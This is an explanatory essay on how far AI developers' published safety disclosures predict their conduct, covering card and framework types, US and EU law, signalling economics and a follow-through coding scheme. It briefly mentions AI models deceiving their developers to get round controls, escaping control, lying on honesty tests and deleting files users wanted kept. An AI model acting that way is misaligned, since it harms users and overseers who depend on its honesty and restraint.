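# Which public safety disclosures by AI developers predict what the developers actually do

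## What AI developers publish about safety, and what each document claims

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually release a new AI model with a report on what it can do, how they tested it and what safeguards they added. They also publish standing policies on severe risks and, occasionally, accounts of something that went wrong. Outside testers publish reports too. All of these are disclosures, meaning public statements by or about a developer on the risks, testing or safeguards of its AI systems.

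Few readers can check a safety disclosure, because the developer has the test logs, internal messages and model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does), while customers, journalists and officials have only the published document. A developer might write, for example, that specialists spent weeks trying to make the model misbehave, that engineers fixed what the specialists found, and that the model is now safe to release. Readers can better judge such a statement if they know what kind of document it comes from, because the kinds differ in who writes them, who can change them later, when they appear and what they claim.

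### The documents

The model card is the oldest of these documents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed it in 2019 as a short sheet published with a trained model, listing its intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people. Developers widely adopted the format, and the name now covers anything from half a page of specifications to a long safety report. The developer writes the card, posts it with the model and can rewrite it at any time. Most of a card describes the model itself, including what it is for, how well it performs and where it fails.

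A system card is the longer report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with the model's release. It typically covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, and the results of red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, decides which results to publish and can revise the text later. The card normally appears on or near release day, after the company has decided to release the model.

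A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a policy in which a developer sets risk thresholds and states what it will do when a model crosses one. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give a novice serious help in making a weapon. METR, a research non-profit that tests the most capable ("frontier") models, compared these policies and listed what they share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers commit to stop deploying or developing a model if it gains a worrying capability before the matching protections are in place. They also state how often they will test, and commit to testing in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities. A framework is not tied to any single release. The developer can amend it, and frameworks usually include terms for doing so.

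An external evaluation report is an account by an outside body, such as a research group, a commercial tester or a government institute, of its own tests or investigation of a developer's model or conduct. The outside body writes the report, but the developer often decides which version of the model the testers get and for how long, and may have a contractual right to see the draft. Many readers see outside work only in a system card, where the paragraph summarising the testers' findings is written by the developer's staff and is therefore the developer's own statement.

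An incident report describes harm, unauthorised model behaviour or a safeguard failure that has already occurred. The developer, a security researcher, a reporter or someone the incident hurt may write it. A developer reporting its own incident chooses how much detail to give and, unless a law sets a deadline, when to report it. Some incident reports go to a government office and never reach the public.

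### Claims about the model, claims about conduct, and promises

Any of these documents can mix statements about the model, statements about what the developer did, and promises about what it will do. The sentences below are invented examples of each.

| Document | About the model | About what the developer did | About what it will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | "Accuracy drops on recordings with background noise." | "We removed test questions from the training data." | Rare |
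| System card | "The model completed none of ten simulated network attacks." | "Outside experts tested the model for three weeks before release." | "We will keep monitoring for misuse." |
| Safety framework | Rare | "Our board approved this policy." | "We will not release a model above this threshold without these safeguards." |
| External evaluation report | "Given more time, the model completed two of the ten attacks." | "The developer gave us an earlier version of the model." | Rare |
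| Incident report | "The model deleted files that the user had asked it to keep." | "We switched the feature off within four hours." | "We will add a confirmation step." |

Someone with access to a model can sometimes check a statement about it by rerunning the test, but a good score alone reveals little about how the developer behaves, because a careless firm's model may pass a test that a careful firm's model fails. Statements about conduct describe what the developer did, so evidence from the testers, calendars or contracts could contradict a claim that outsiders tested a model for three weeks. A promise becomes checkable once the situation it covers has arisen. Outsiders can therefore compare conduct claims and promises with the developer's actions. A developer's follow-through is the degree to which later evidence shows that it did what it had said.

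In real documents the categories overlap. A statement that the model completed none of ten attacks is also an implicit claim about conduct, because readers who take the score at face value are trusting that the company ran the test properly, on the version it then released.

### What companies promised governments

Much of this publishing is based on two sets of public promises. In July 2023 the White House announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The White House's fuller text from that September, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), lists eight commitments. The most relevant one here is to publish a report for every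 significant new public release within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

The September text's commitments about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the company's most advanced model at the time. A company could release a smaller, cheaper model to far more users and publish nothing about that model's safety without breaking the commitments. Companies may also leave out results on dangerous capabilities if they judge that publishing them would be irresponsible. The text names no inspector or penalty. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

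Compliance has been uneven, as far as outsiders can tell. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* graded 16 companies against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The grades were based on publicly disclosed behaviour, so a company with good security could still score zero if it had published nothing about it.

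The second set of promises came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and concerned safety frameworks. Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including the large American developers, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025.

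The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) goes further than the White House document on one point. Signatories are to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below them. Outsiders can check whether a company keeps this promise, at least where its threshold is clear enough for them to see a model cross it. The wording is looser elsewhere. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive out of proportion to the public benefit. They must explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

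### What the law now requires

Since 2025, some of these promises have become legally binding. By October 2026, three American states had passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California was the first, with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

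Under SB 53, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and OpenAI has already faced a complaint under SB 53. The developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, protections, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The law prescribes no particular threshold or safeguard, so the framework's content is largely the company's choice. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

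Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer must give basic information such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The law does not require it to use outside evaluators for the model. A system card that contains the required information is sufficient. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

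The ban on misleading statements bears most directly on whether to believe a disclosure. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving help with weapons, certain unsupervised crimes by a model, or a model's escape from control. The ban would therefore not cover a false claim in a system card about bias or everyday misuse, though other laws might.

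The threshold for reporting incidents is similarly high. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. At least one known incident has fallen below the threshold. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the public will see only anonymised, aggregated information in yearly summaries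 from January 2027.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) explain that under this design, companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the claims. They add that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

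New York's law closely follows California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and sets a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. In November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, and another state office opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

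A law the Illinois governor signed in July 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, from 2028, to assess whether they have substantially complied. Neither of the other states requires this, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes it as the first such mandate in the United States. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. It sees unredacted versions of what the developer published, and the developer must post the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The framework duty also starts in 2028, and registration starts in January 2027.

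The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories whose models pose what the act calls systemic risk agree to write a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and the measures against them. The AI Office receives the full model reports, but the code calls for public summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

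## How to tell whether a disclosure could be a costly signal

A careless developer can publish the same reassuring sentences as a careful one, so a reader needs some reason to think a careless developer would not have published a given disclosure. Since the 1970s, economists have modeled when an interested party's statements are informative, mostly in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Several researchers have applied these models to AI.

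### Why the cost must differ between firms

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) contains the basic result. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see how much education the applicant has. Education can inform the employer even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that it costs productive people less money or effort to acquire. If the cost is the same for everyone, all applicants respond to the offered wage in the same way and the employer cannot tell them apart.

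In Spence's numerical example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive applicants *y*, counting effort as well as money, and costs the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y\** brings a gain of 1. Suppose *y\** is 1.5. Reaching it would cost the less productive applicants 1.5, which is more than they would gain, so they don't. It costs the more productive ones only 0.75, so they do. The employer is then right to believe that applicants who reach *y\** are worth 2. Education separates the two groups only if *y\** is between 1 and 2. If it were 0.8, both groups would reach it, and if it were 2.5, neither would.

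The same condition applies to a safety disclosure. Let B be what a developer gains when readers believe it, through sales, investment or lighter regulation. The disclosure separates the two kinds of firm if

cost to a firm that behaves as claimed < B < cost to a firm that does not.

Cost here includes all consequences of the disclosure, such as a fine for lying. Both firms publish if both costs are below B, and neither does if both are above it.

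The amount a developer spends on a disclosure is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a costly signal. A 200-page system card might take $2 million of staff time, but if a careless firm could produce the same card for the same amount, publishing it does not show that the developer is careful, though the card may still contain useful facts about the model. Long reports are also getting cheaper to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025) study how language models have disrupted the signalling value of written job applications, and a company can use the same tools to draft a polished safety report.

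In Spence's model, a characteristic can be a good signal for one kind of job and useless for another, because some abilities may make it easier to acquire and others may not. Similarly, a detailed technical report may come easily to a skilled team, whether or not the team is cautious. Employers in the model also see how the people they hire perform and correct their beliefs, but readers of system cards seldom find out what the developer did, so they could be wrong for years about what a long system card means.

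### Claims that nobody can check

Many safety statements cost nothing to make, and no outsider could show them to be false. One example is a company's claim that safety is central to everything it does. Economists call such statements cheap talk and have found that they can carry some information, but only under a fairly demanding condition.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the facts and can lie without penalty, and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. The message is more informative when the two sides want similar things.

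A standard version of the model shows why. Suppose an AI model's safety runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants readers to think it is 0.1 safer than it is. Exact reports would not work, because the developer would add 0.1 and readers would learn to subtract it. Two rough messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", can work. Readers would estimate safety at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants readers to estimate 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. If its model is safer, it prefers "above 0.3". If its model is less safe, it prefers "below 0.3", because 0.65 is too far above the estimate it wants. A developer that wanted to exaggerate by only 0.01 could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, readers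 should ignore its messages.

The developer in this example reports the range honestly because it does not want to look *too* safe. A company selling a model usually wants customers to think the model is as safe as possible, whatever the truth. Every company would then choose the most flattering message available, and readers would learn nothing from it. Rosenstock (2023) similarly concludes in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that statements of ethical commitment cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. To do so, they would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, but a firm can make them without changing its behaviour.

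### Claims that outsiders can check

Silence is informative if a developer can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the approach to two papers from 1981.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to explain unravelling, in which firms with good news disclose it, silence then looks worse, and nearly every firm ends up disclosing. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may say nothing or make any true statement, such as "at least six". A seller with seven apples would earn more by saying "at least seven", so buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and silence to mean an empty box. Because buyers assume the worst that a statement allows, the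 seller does best by giving the exact number. By this reasoning, readers would take "the model passed most of our safety tests" to mean that it passed just over half.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but may not misreport any. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect withholding, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

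A disclosure can be a costly signal only if it is precise enough for someone to prove it false. A claim about a diamond's weight is precise enough. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't easily check because "best" has no exact meaning. "Our strongest safeguards yet" is hard to check for the same reason. If a developer gives the number of tests, the dates and the names of the testers, outsiders have something to check.

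Most AI disclosures fall between the two kinds of model. Developers can lie, but they may be penalized for some lies, and laws such as California's SB 53 have increased the penalties for false claims about catastrophic risk. Even when outsiders can check a claim, unravelling can fail in at least three ways.

Readers may not know whether the firm has anything to disclose. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Suppose instead that half of all sellers have never looked inside their boxes and cannot prove it, and that every number of apples is equally likely. Sellers who know they have fewer than about 41 apples then stay silent, because buyers cannot tell them apart from sellers who have not looked. Buyers correctly value a silent seller's box at about 41 apples on average. Similarly, an AI developer that says nothing about a dangerous capability may have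 found it or may never have run the test. A rule that requires every developer to run the test and report that it did so would remove much of this ambiguity.

Disclosure may also be expensive or dangerous. Grossman assumes that communicating and verifying a fact costs almost nothing. If proving the number of apples cost as much as ten apples are worth, and every seller knew the number, sellers with fewer than 20 would keep quiet, because the proof would cost more than it added to the price. AI developers can point to more serious harms. A full account of a biological-weapons test might help someone build a weapon, and a description of security measures might help a thief. Careful firms therefore have a legitimate reason for silence, and careless firms can give the same reason. This also makes it hard to interpret the many zero grades for the security of model weights under the White House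 commitments.

Finally, readers may not hold a developer's silence against it. In a laboratory game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Most readers of AI safety documents get very little feedback, so a developer may reasonably expect readers not to penalise its omissions.

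In Grossman's account, a seller can offer a warranty when quality is too hard to verify. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down. A seller who knows that the car is bad expects to pay out more often on a warranty against breakdowns. An AI developer could likewise promise to compensate customers for specified failures, such as an agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. That promise would cost a careless firm more than a careful one, even if no outsider saw its test results.

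### Four ways to attach a cost

Developers can also make a claim more believable by taking on a cost that a firm with other intentions would avoid. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts such costs into four types. Its main audience is policymakers who need to judge the intentions of governments and companies.

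*Tying hands* means making a public commitment that will be costly to break. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. A firm that intends to run the tests expects no extra cost from promising them, while one that intends to skip them risks embarrassment or worse. This difference can make the commitment a costly signal, but only if someone would notice a broken promise.

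*Sunk costs* are money that a firm spends at the start and cannot recover, such as a large investment in testing facilities. Outsiders can easily see this spending, but a rich and careless company may also find a testing centre worth building for the publicity. The investment distinguishes careful firms from careless ones only if the facilities are worth much less to a company that does not intend to use them.

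*Installment costs* are incurred over time. CSET suggests ongoing verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. If a developer gave inspectors standing access to its chip records, it would be inconvenienced every month, and outsiders could notice if the access stopped, which they can't do with a one-time announcement at a summit.

A firm pays *reducible costs* up front but can earn them back, depending on what it does next. For example, a firm might invest in more interpretable models, whose internal workings engineers can examine. It may recover the money through fewer failures, but only if it uses the research. These costs come closest to meeting Spence's condition, because the same initial spending ends up costing a careful firm less.

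In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same four types to ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a public commitment reassures other countries only if even an aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it expects to gain. If the gains from later aggression are large enough, such a government can behave well, wait until it is strong and then break its word. Companies may have a weaker version of this motive. A start-up that hopes to dominate a very large market can gain by building a reputation for caution while its models are weak and caution requires little sacrifice.

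### The delayed release of Claude

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not release it. Imbrie and colleagues read the delay as a costly signal that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, because the company gave up potential revenue by waiting until a competitor had a similarly capable product. They contrasted this with the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4. Researchers received the card well, but they thought it was a less successful signal of commitment because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had led competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews.

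The comparison caused trouble because Toner also sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the paper seemed to criticise his company's safety efforts while praising its biggest rival. Altman told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and that the paper was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how the public can understand the intentions of countries and companies. Altman's complaint was about who published the argument and the damage it did, not about whether the delay was a good signal.

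It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude was a costly signal, because outsiders could not see the unreleased model and depend largely on the company's own account of when it was ready and why it was held back. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had feared starting an arms race and that the decision was "very commercially expensive". He was estimating his own company's sacrifice at a time when a reputation for caution was useful to it.

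A firm might also have delayed a launch because it was short of computing power, unsure of its product or worried about bad publicity, and it would have lost much less by waiting. The lost revenue signals caution only if Anthropic could have launched successfully in 2022. Internal records from that year might show whether this was possible, but they are not public.

Imbrie and colleagues classed the delay as an installment cost, which is also doubtful. Their summary defines installment costs as ones the sender will pay in the future, but the sales Anthropic missed in 2022 are gone whatever it does next, which makes them a sunk cost. A sunk cost can reveal what a company's leaders wanted when they paid it, but it gives them no reason to behave well afterwards.

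Even so, the delay is better evidence than any statement of values, because a company that cared only about sales would have had a strong reason to launch first, and Anthropic did not launch first. How much weight the delay deserves depends on how ready the product was, and outsiders know that mainly from the company.

### When a warning might be marketing

Readers usually give extra weight to a disclosure that harms the company making it. A company's warnings about its own model can help the company as well as harm it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to offer to the public. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, says the company judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release and gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could get ahead of attackers.

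The announcement drew both alarm and scepticism. A report from TPI Media Group noted that awe at Anthropic's technology is good for its business and would make the company more attractive if, as rumoured, it soon sold shares to the public. Saying that a model is dangerously good at hacking also implies that it is very good at software, so the warning itself may raise B in the condition above. Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from general sale was stronger evidence, since a company that did not believe its own warning would have had less reason to give up that revenue. It is unclear how much revenue Anthropic gave up, because selected partners still had access.

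Competitors have another reason to distrust a warning, since it may persuade them to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If one lab selects evidence to make the danger look worse, the other may stop trusting shared evidence altogether. Fear of falling behind may also lead the labs to set their risk threshold for acting too high, so that even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together.

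The model implies that a rival is most likely to believe a warning when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A developer that is far ahead may therefore see a real danger before anyone else and have the most trouble convincing others of it. Readers of a warning can check whether a competitor or outside tester has a similar model and could soon repeat the test. If nobody is close, the developer can still make its warning more credible by letting outsiders run the test on its own model.

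### What a $1 million fine can do

A numerical example shows how large the cost of lying has to be. Assume that a false safety claim is worth $100 million to a developer if readers believe it, and that the maximum fine is $1 million, as it is for one violation of SB 53. The true value of a false claim would vary a great deal between companies and claims.

Suppose first that exposure is certain. The careless developer gains $100 million, pays a $1 million fine and is $99 million better off, so it publishes. A careful developer publishes too, so publication doesn't show which developer is careful. The result is the same for any gain above $1 million. A regulator would need to prove 100 separate violations, each with the maximum fine, to cancel out the $100 million gain.

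In practice exposure is uncertain. If *p* is the chance that someone exposes the lie, F is the fine and L is everything else the developer would lose, lying fails to pay only when

*p* × (F + L) > B.

With B at $100 million and F at $1 million, the other losses have to exceed these amounts:

| Chance of exposure | Total loss needed if exposed | Part that must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $99 million |
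| 50% | $200 million | $199 million |
| 20% | $500 million | $499 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $999 million |

The rest would have to come from customers who leave, staff who resign, lawsuits, or readers who stop believing the company's later statements. Loss of reputation may be the largest of these for a big developer. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, and Spence notes that signalling costs do for them roughly what reputation does for more prominent players. AI companies publish repeatedly, so they have more to lose from one exposed lie.

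Careful firms also need protection from being wrongly discredited. Suppose a firm loses $600 million in total if its claim is discredited, and outsiders discredit 20% of false claims and 2% of true ones. The careless firm expects to lose $120 million by publishing, which is more than the claim is worth. The careful firm expects to lose $12 million and still gains, so only the careful firm publishes and the disclosure distinguishes the two. If outsiders catch only 10% of false claims, the careless firm's expected loss falls to $60 million, less than the claim is worth, and it publishes too. The disclosure then no longer distinguishes the firms, even though the penalties and the text are the same.

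### Questions to ask of a disclosure

*Could a careless firm publish the same text?* Rosenstock uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for. A statement of principles is almost completely fakeable. A test result is less so, but firms can fake measurements too. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the company's software recognised official tests and reduced emissions while they were running. The AI policy researcher Brundage mentions the scandal as a warning in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, and describes an AI equivalent in which a lab deceptively chooses which model to show to outside auditors. The auditors' report could then be accurate about the model they saw but misleading about the one on sale.

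*Who could catch a falsehood?* Customers can sometimes rerun a test on a released model, but employees may be the only ones who know that managers shortened the testing or left out a bad result. Brundage proposes paying people well for exposing false claims about AI, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for tips about financial fraud. In the example above, such rewards would raise *p*. Raising it from 10% to 20% halves the penalty needed to deter a lie. A contract that stops testers from speaking in public lowers *p*.

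The threat of a penalty for a false disclosure deters a developer less the later the falsehood would come out. A developer that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a $100 million loss three years away as worth about $75 million today, and managers who expect to leave before then may discount it much more. Promises are also less reliable because the sender's intentions can change after the signal, as people leave or change their minds. Patell and Guest call this type shift. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, while Toner lost her board seat. Anyone relying on a promise made by the earlier board would have had to ask whether the new one felt bound by it.

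An estimate of what a developer would lose by making a false disclosure has to include losses outside the law, which are easy to overestimate. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Customers may be equally forgiving if a developer's broken promise gets them a better model three months earlier. Employees, investors and large business clients may care more, particularly if the falsehood exposes them to losses of their own.

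A system card might claim that outside experts tested the model for three weeks before release. A careless firm could make this claim after a three-day test, and if the card didn't name the testers, only they and the firm would know it was false. If the card gives the testers' names and the test dates, and their contract leaves them free to object, they could quickly contradict a false claim.

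## How to find out what a developer actually did

Like testers, former employees, journalists, courts and regulators can contradict a developer's false claim, and sometimes the company corrects its own account. Each of these sources sees only part of what happened and has its own reasons to report some facts and omit others.

### Where the evidence comes from

People outside a company often learn about a failure because it hurt someone. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide. The Index is a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In one case, Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. A family can show what the chatbot wrote but has to infer what managers decided.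 And if a company skips a test but no one has been harmed yet, there is no victim to report it.

Journalists can learn more about what happens inside a company through leaks. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the paper that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. But a leaker may have a grievance or know only part of the story. Journalists also write more about famous companies, and people rarely leak that testing took as long as planned.

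Court records are some of the best evidence available, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and make its managers testify under oath. The complaint that opens a case is much weaker evidence, because it contains only one side's allegations. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Until a court tests the evidence, the suit mainly shows what the states believe. Many cases also settle before the public sees any documents.

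Former staff know how the company made decisions, at least in their own team. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 and warned publicly about the risks. People who leave unhappy have more reason to speak. Others stay silent because they own shares or have signed a contract that forbids criticism. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers marked Meta down for actively enforcing such a contract. Silence from a company's former employees is therefore poor evidence that it behaved well.

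Regulators can demand documents that journalists can't get, but they may not publish them, as with California's incident reports. They tend to investigate where the law gives them power or where someone has complained, so the absence of a case may only mean that no regulator has investigated.

Outside testers can check a model's behaviour without relying on anyone's account of it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly asks OpenAI and DeepSeek models about more than 400 social issues and records which requests they refuse. The system detected changes in company policy, including some the companies had not announced. Such tests show that a model changed, but not who decided to change it or why. Testers invited by a company before release may see more, but they depend on the company for access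 and may hesitate to criticise it.

Dated copies of a company's web pages show what it promised and when it changed the wording. Most edits are trivial. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), an entry from a service that tracks company policies, records two changed sentences in July 2026, where OpenAI had removed the title from the opening line and added a loading indicator. A count of edits is therefore useless until someone reads them, and even an important edit shows only that the promise changed.

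The developer has the most complete records and the strongest motive to present them favorably. Its later reviews deserve more trust where they contain admissions, but an admission can also support a change the developer wants to make. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, wrote that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. The admission is uncomfortable for the company, but he also used it to argue for dropping the framework's binding commitments.

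Two sources support each other only if they learned the facts separately. Five articles that rely on the same leaked memo are one source.

### Write down the claim first

Before looking at later evidence, a reader should copy the developer's exact words, note the date and the model they refer to, and save the page. The reader should then write down what the developer would have to do to keep the promise, and by when.

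The order matters because readers can easily interpret a promise differently once they know the outcome. The same testing could seem to break the promise "We will test the model thoroughly before release" after a scandal and to keep it after a quiet year. A reader who starts from the scandal can also search a long document for a sentence the developer seems to have violated. If the developer has since edited the page, the current version may contain a weaker promise than the one people relied on.

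### Six codes for follow-through

The later sections sort claims into six codes. The examples below all use one invented promise: "Outside experts will test the model for three weeks before release."

| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did what the text required, on time. | The testers confirm that they had three weeks before release. |
| Kept late | The developer did all that the text required, but after the deadline. | The testers had three weeks, but the third week fell after release. |
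| Narrowed | The developer changed the text to require less before the promise fell due. | A month before testing, the developer changes "three weeks" to "one week". |
| Reinterpreted after the fact | Once the promise fell due, the developer relied on a reading that the text allows but few readers would have expected. | After release, the developer explains that "outside experts" included staff of its parent company. |
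| Broken | The developer did not do what the text required, and no plausible reading excuses it. | The testers' dated records show that they had three days. |
| Cannot be checked | The public evidence does not settle the question. | The developer does not name the testers, and none of them comes forward. |

For statements about past conduct, "kept" means that later evidence confirms the statement, and "broken" means that later evidence contradicts it. A single anonymous account is not enough to justify "broken". A promise gets no code before it is due, unless the developer has already narrowed it.

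Each code has a real example. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments had reported their leading model's capabilities by the end of 2024, so they kept that part of the promise for that model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, kept its promise late by publishing a full safety framework six months after the deadline. Anthropic narrowed its framework in February 2026 by dropping a commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. OpenAI reinterpreted its framework after the fact. It rated a coding model as high-risk for hacking that same month, then argued that the framework's safeguards against misaligned behaviour applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher describes the last three cases.

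*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a safety framework by November 2025. Anyone could see that these companies had broken their promise, because they had promised to publish. But outsiders cannot check whether most White House signatories set up the insider-threat detection programmes they promised, because most have published nothing about them.

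The line between "reinterpreted" and "broken" is the hardest to draw. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. The company soon released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on it, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. Gallagher classes this as ignoring the rules. Under the scheme here, the classification depends on the framework's text on the day of release, not on what the company said afterwards. If the text made no exception that could plausibly cover coding models, the promise was broken.

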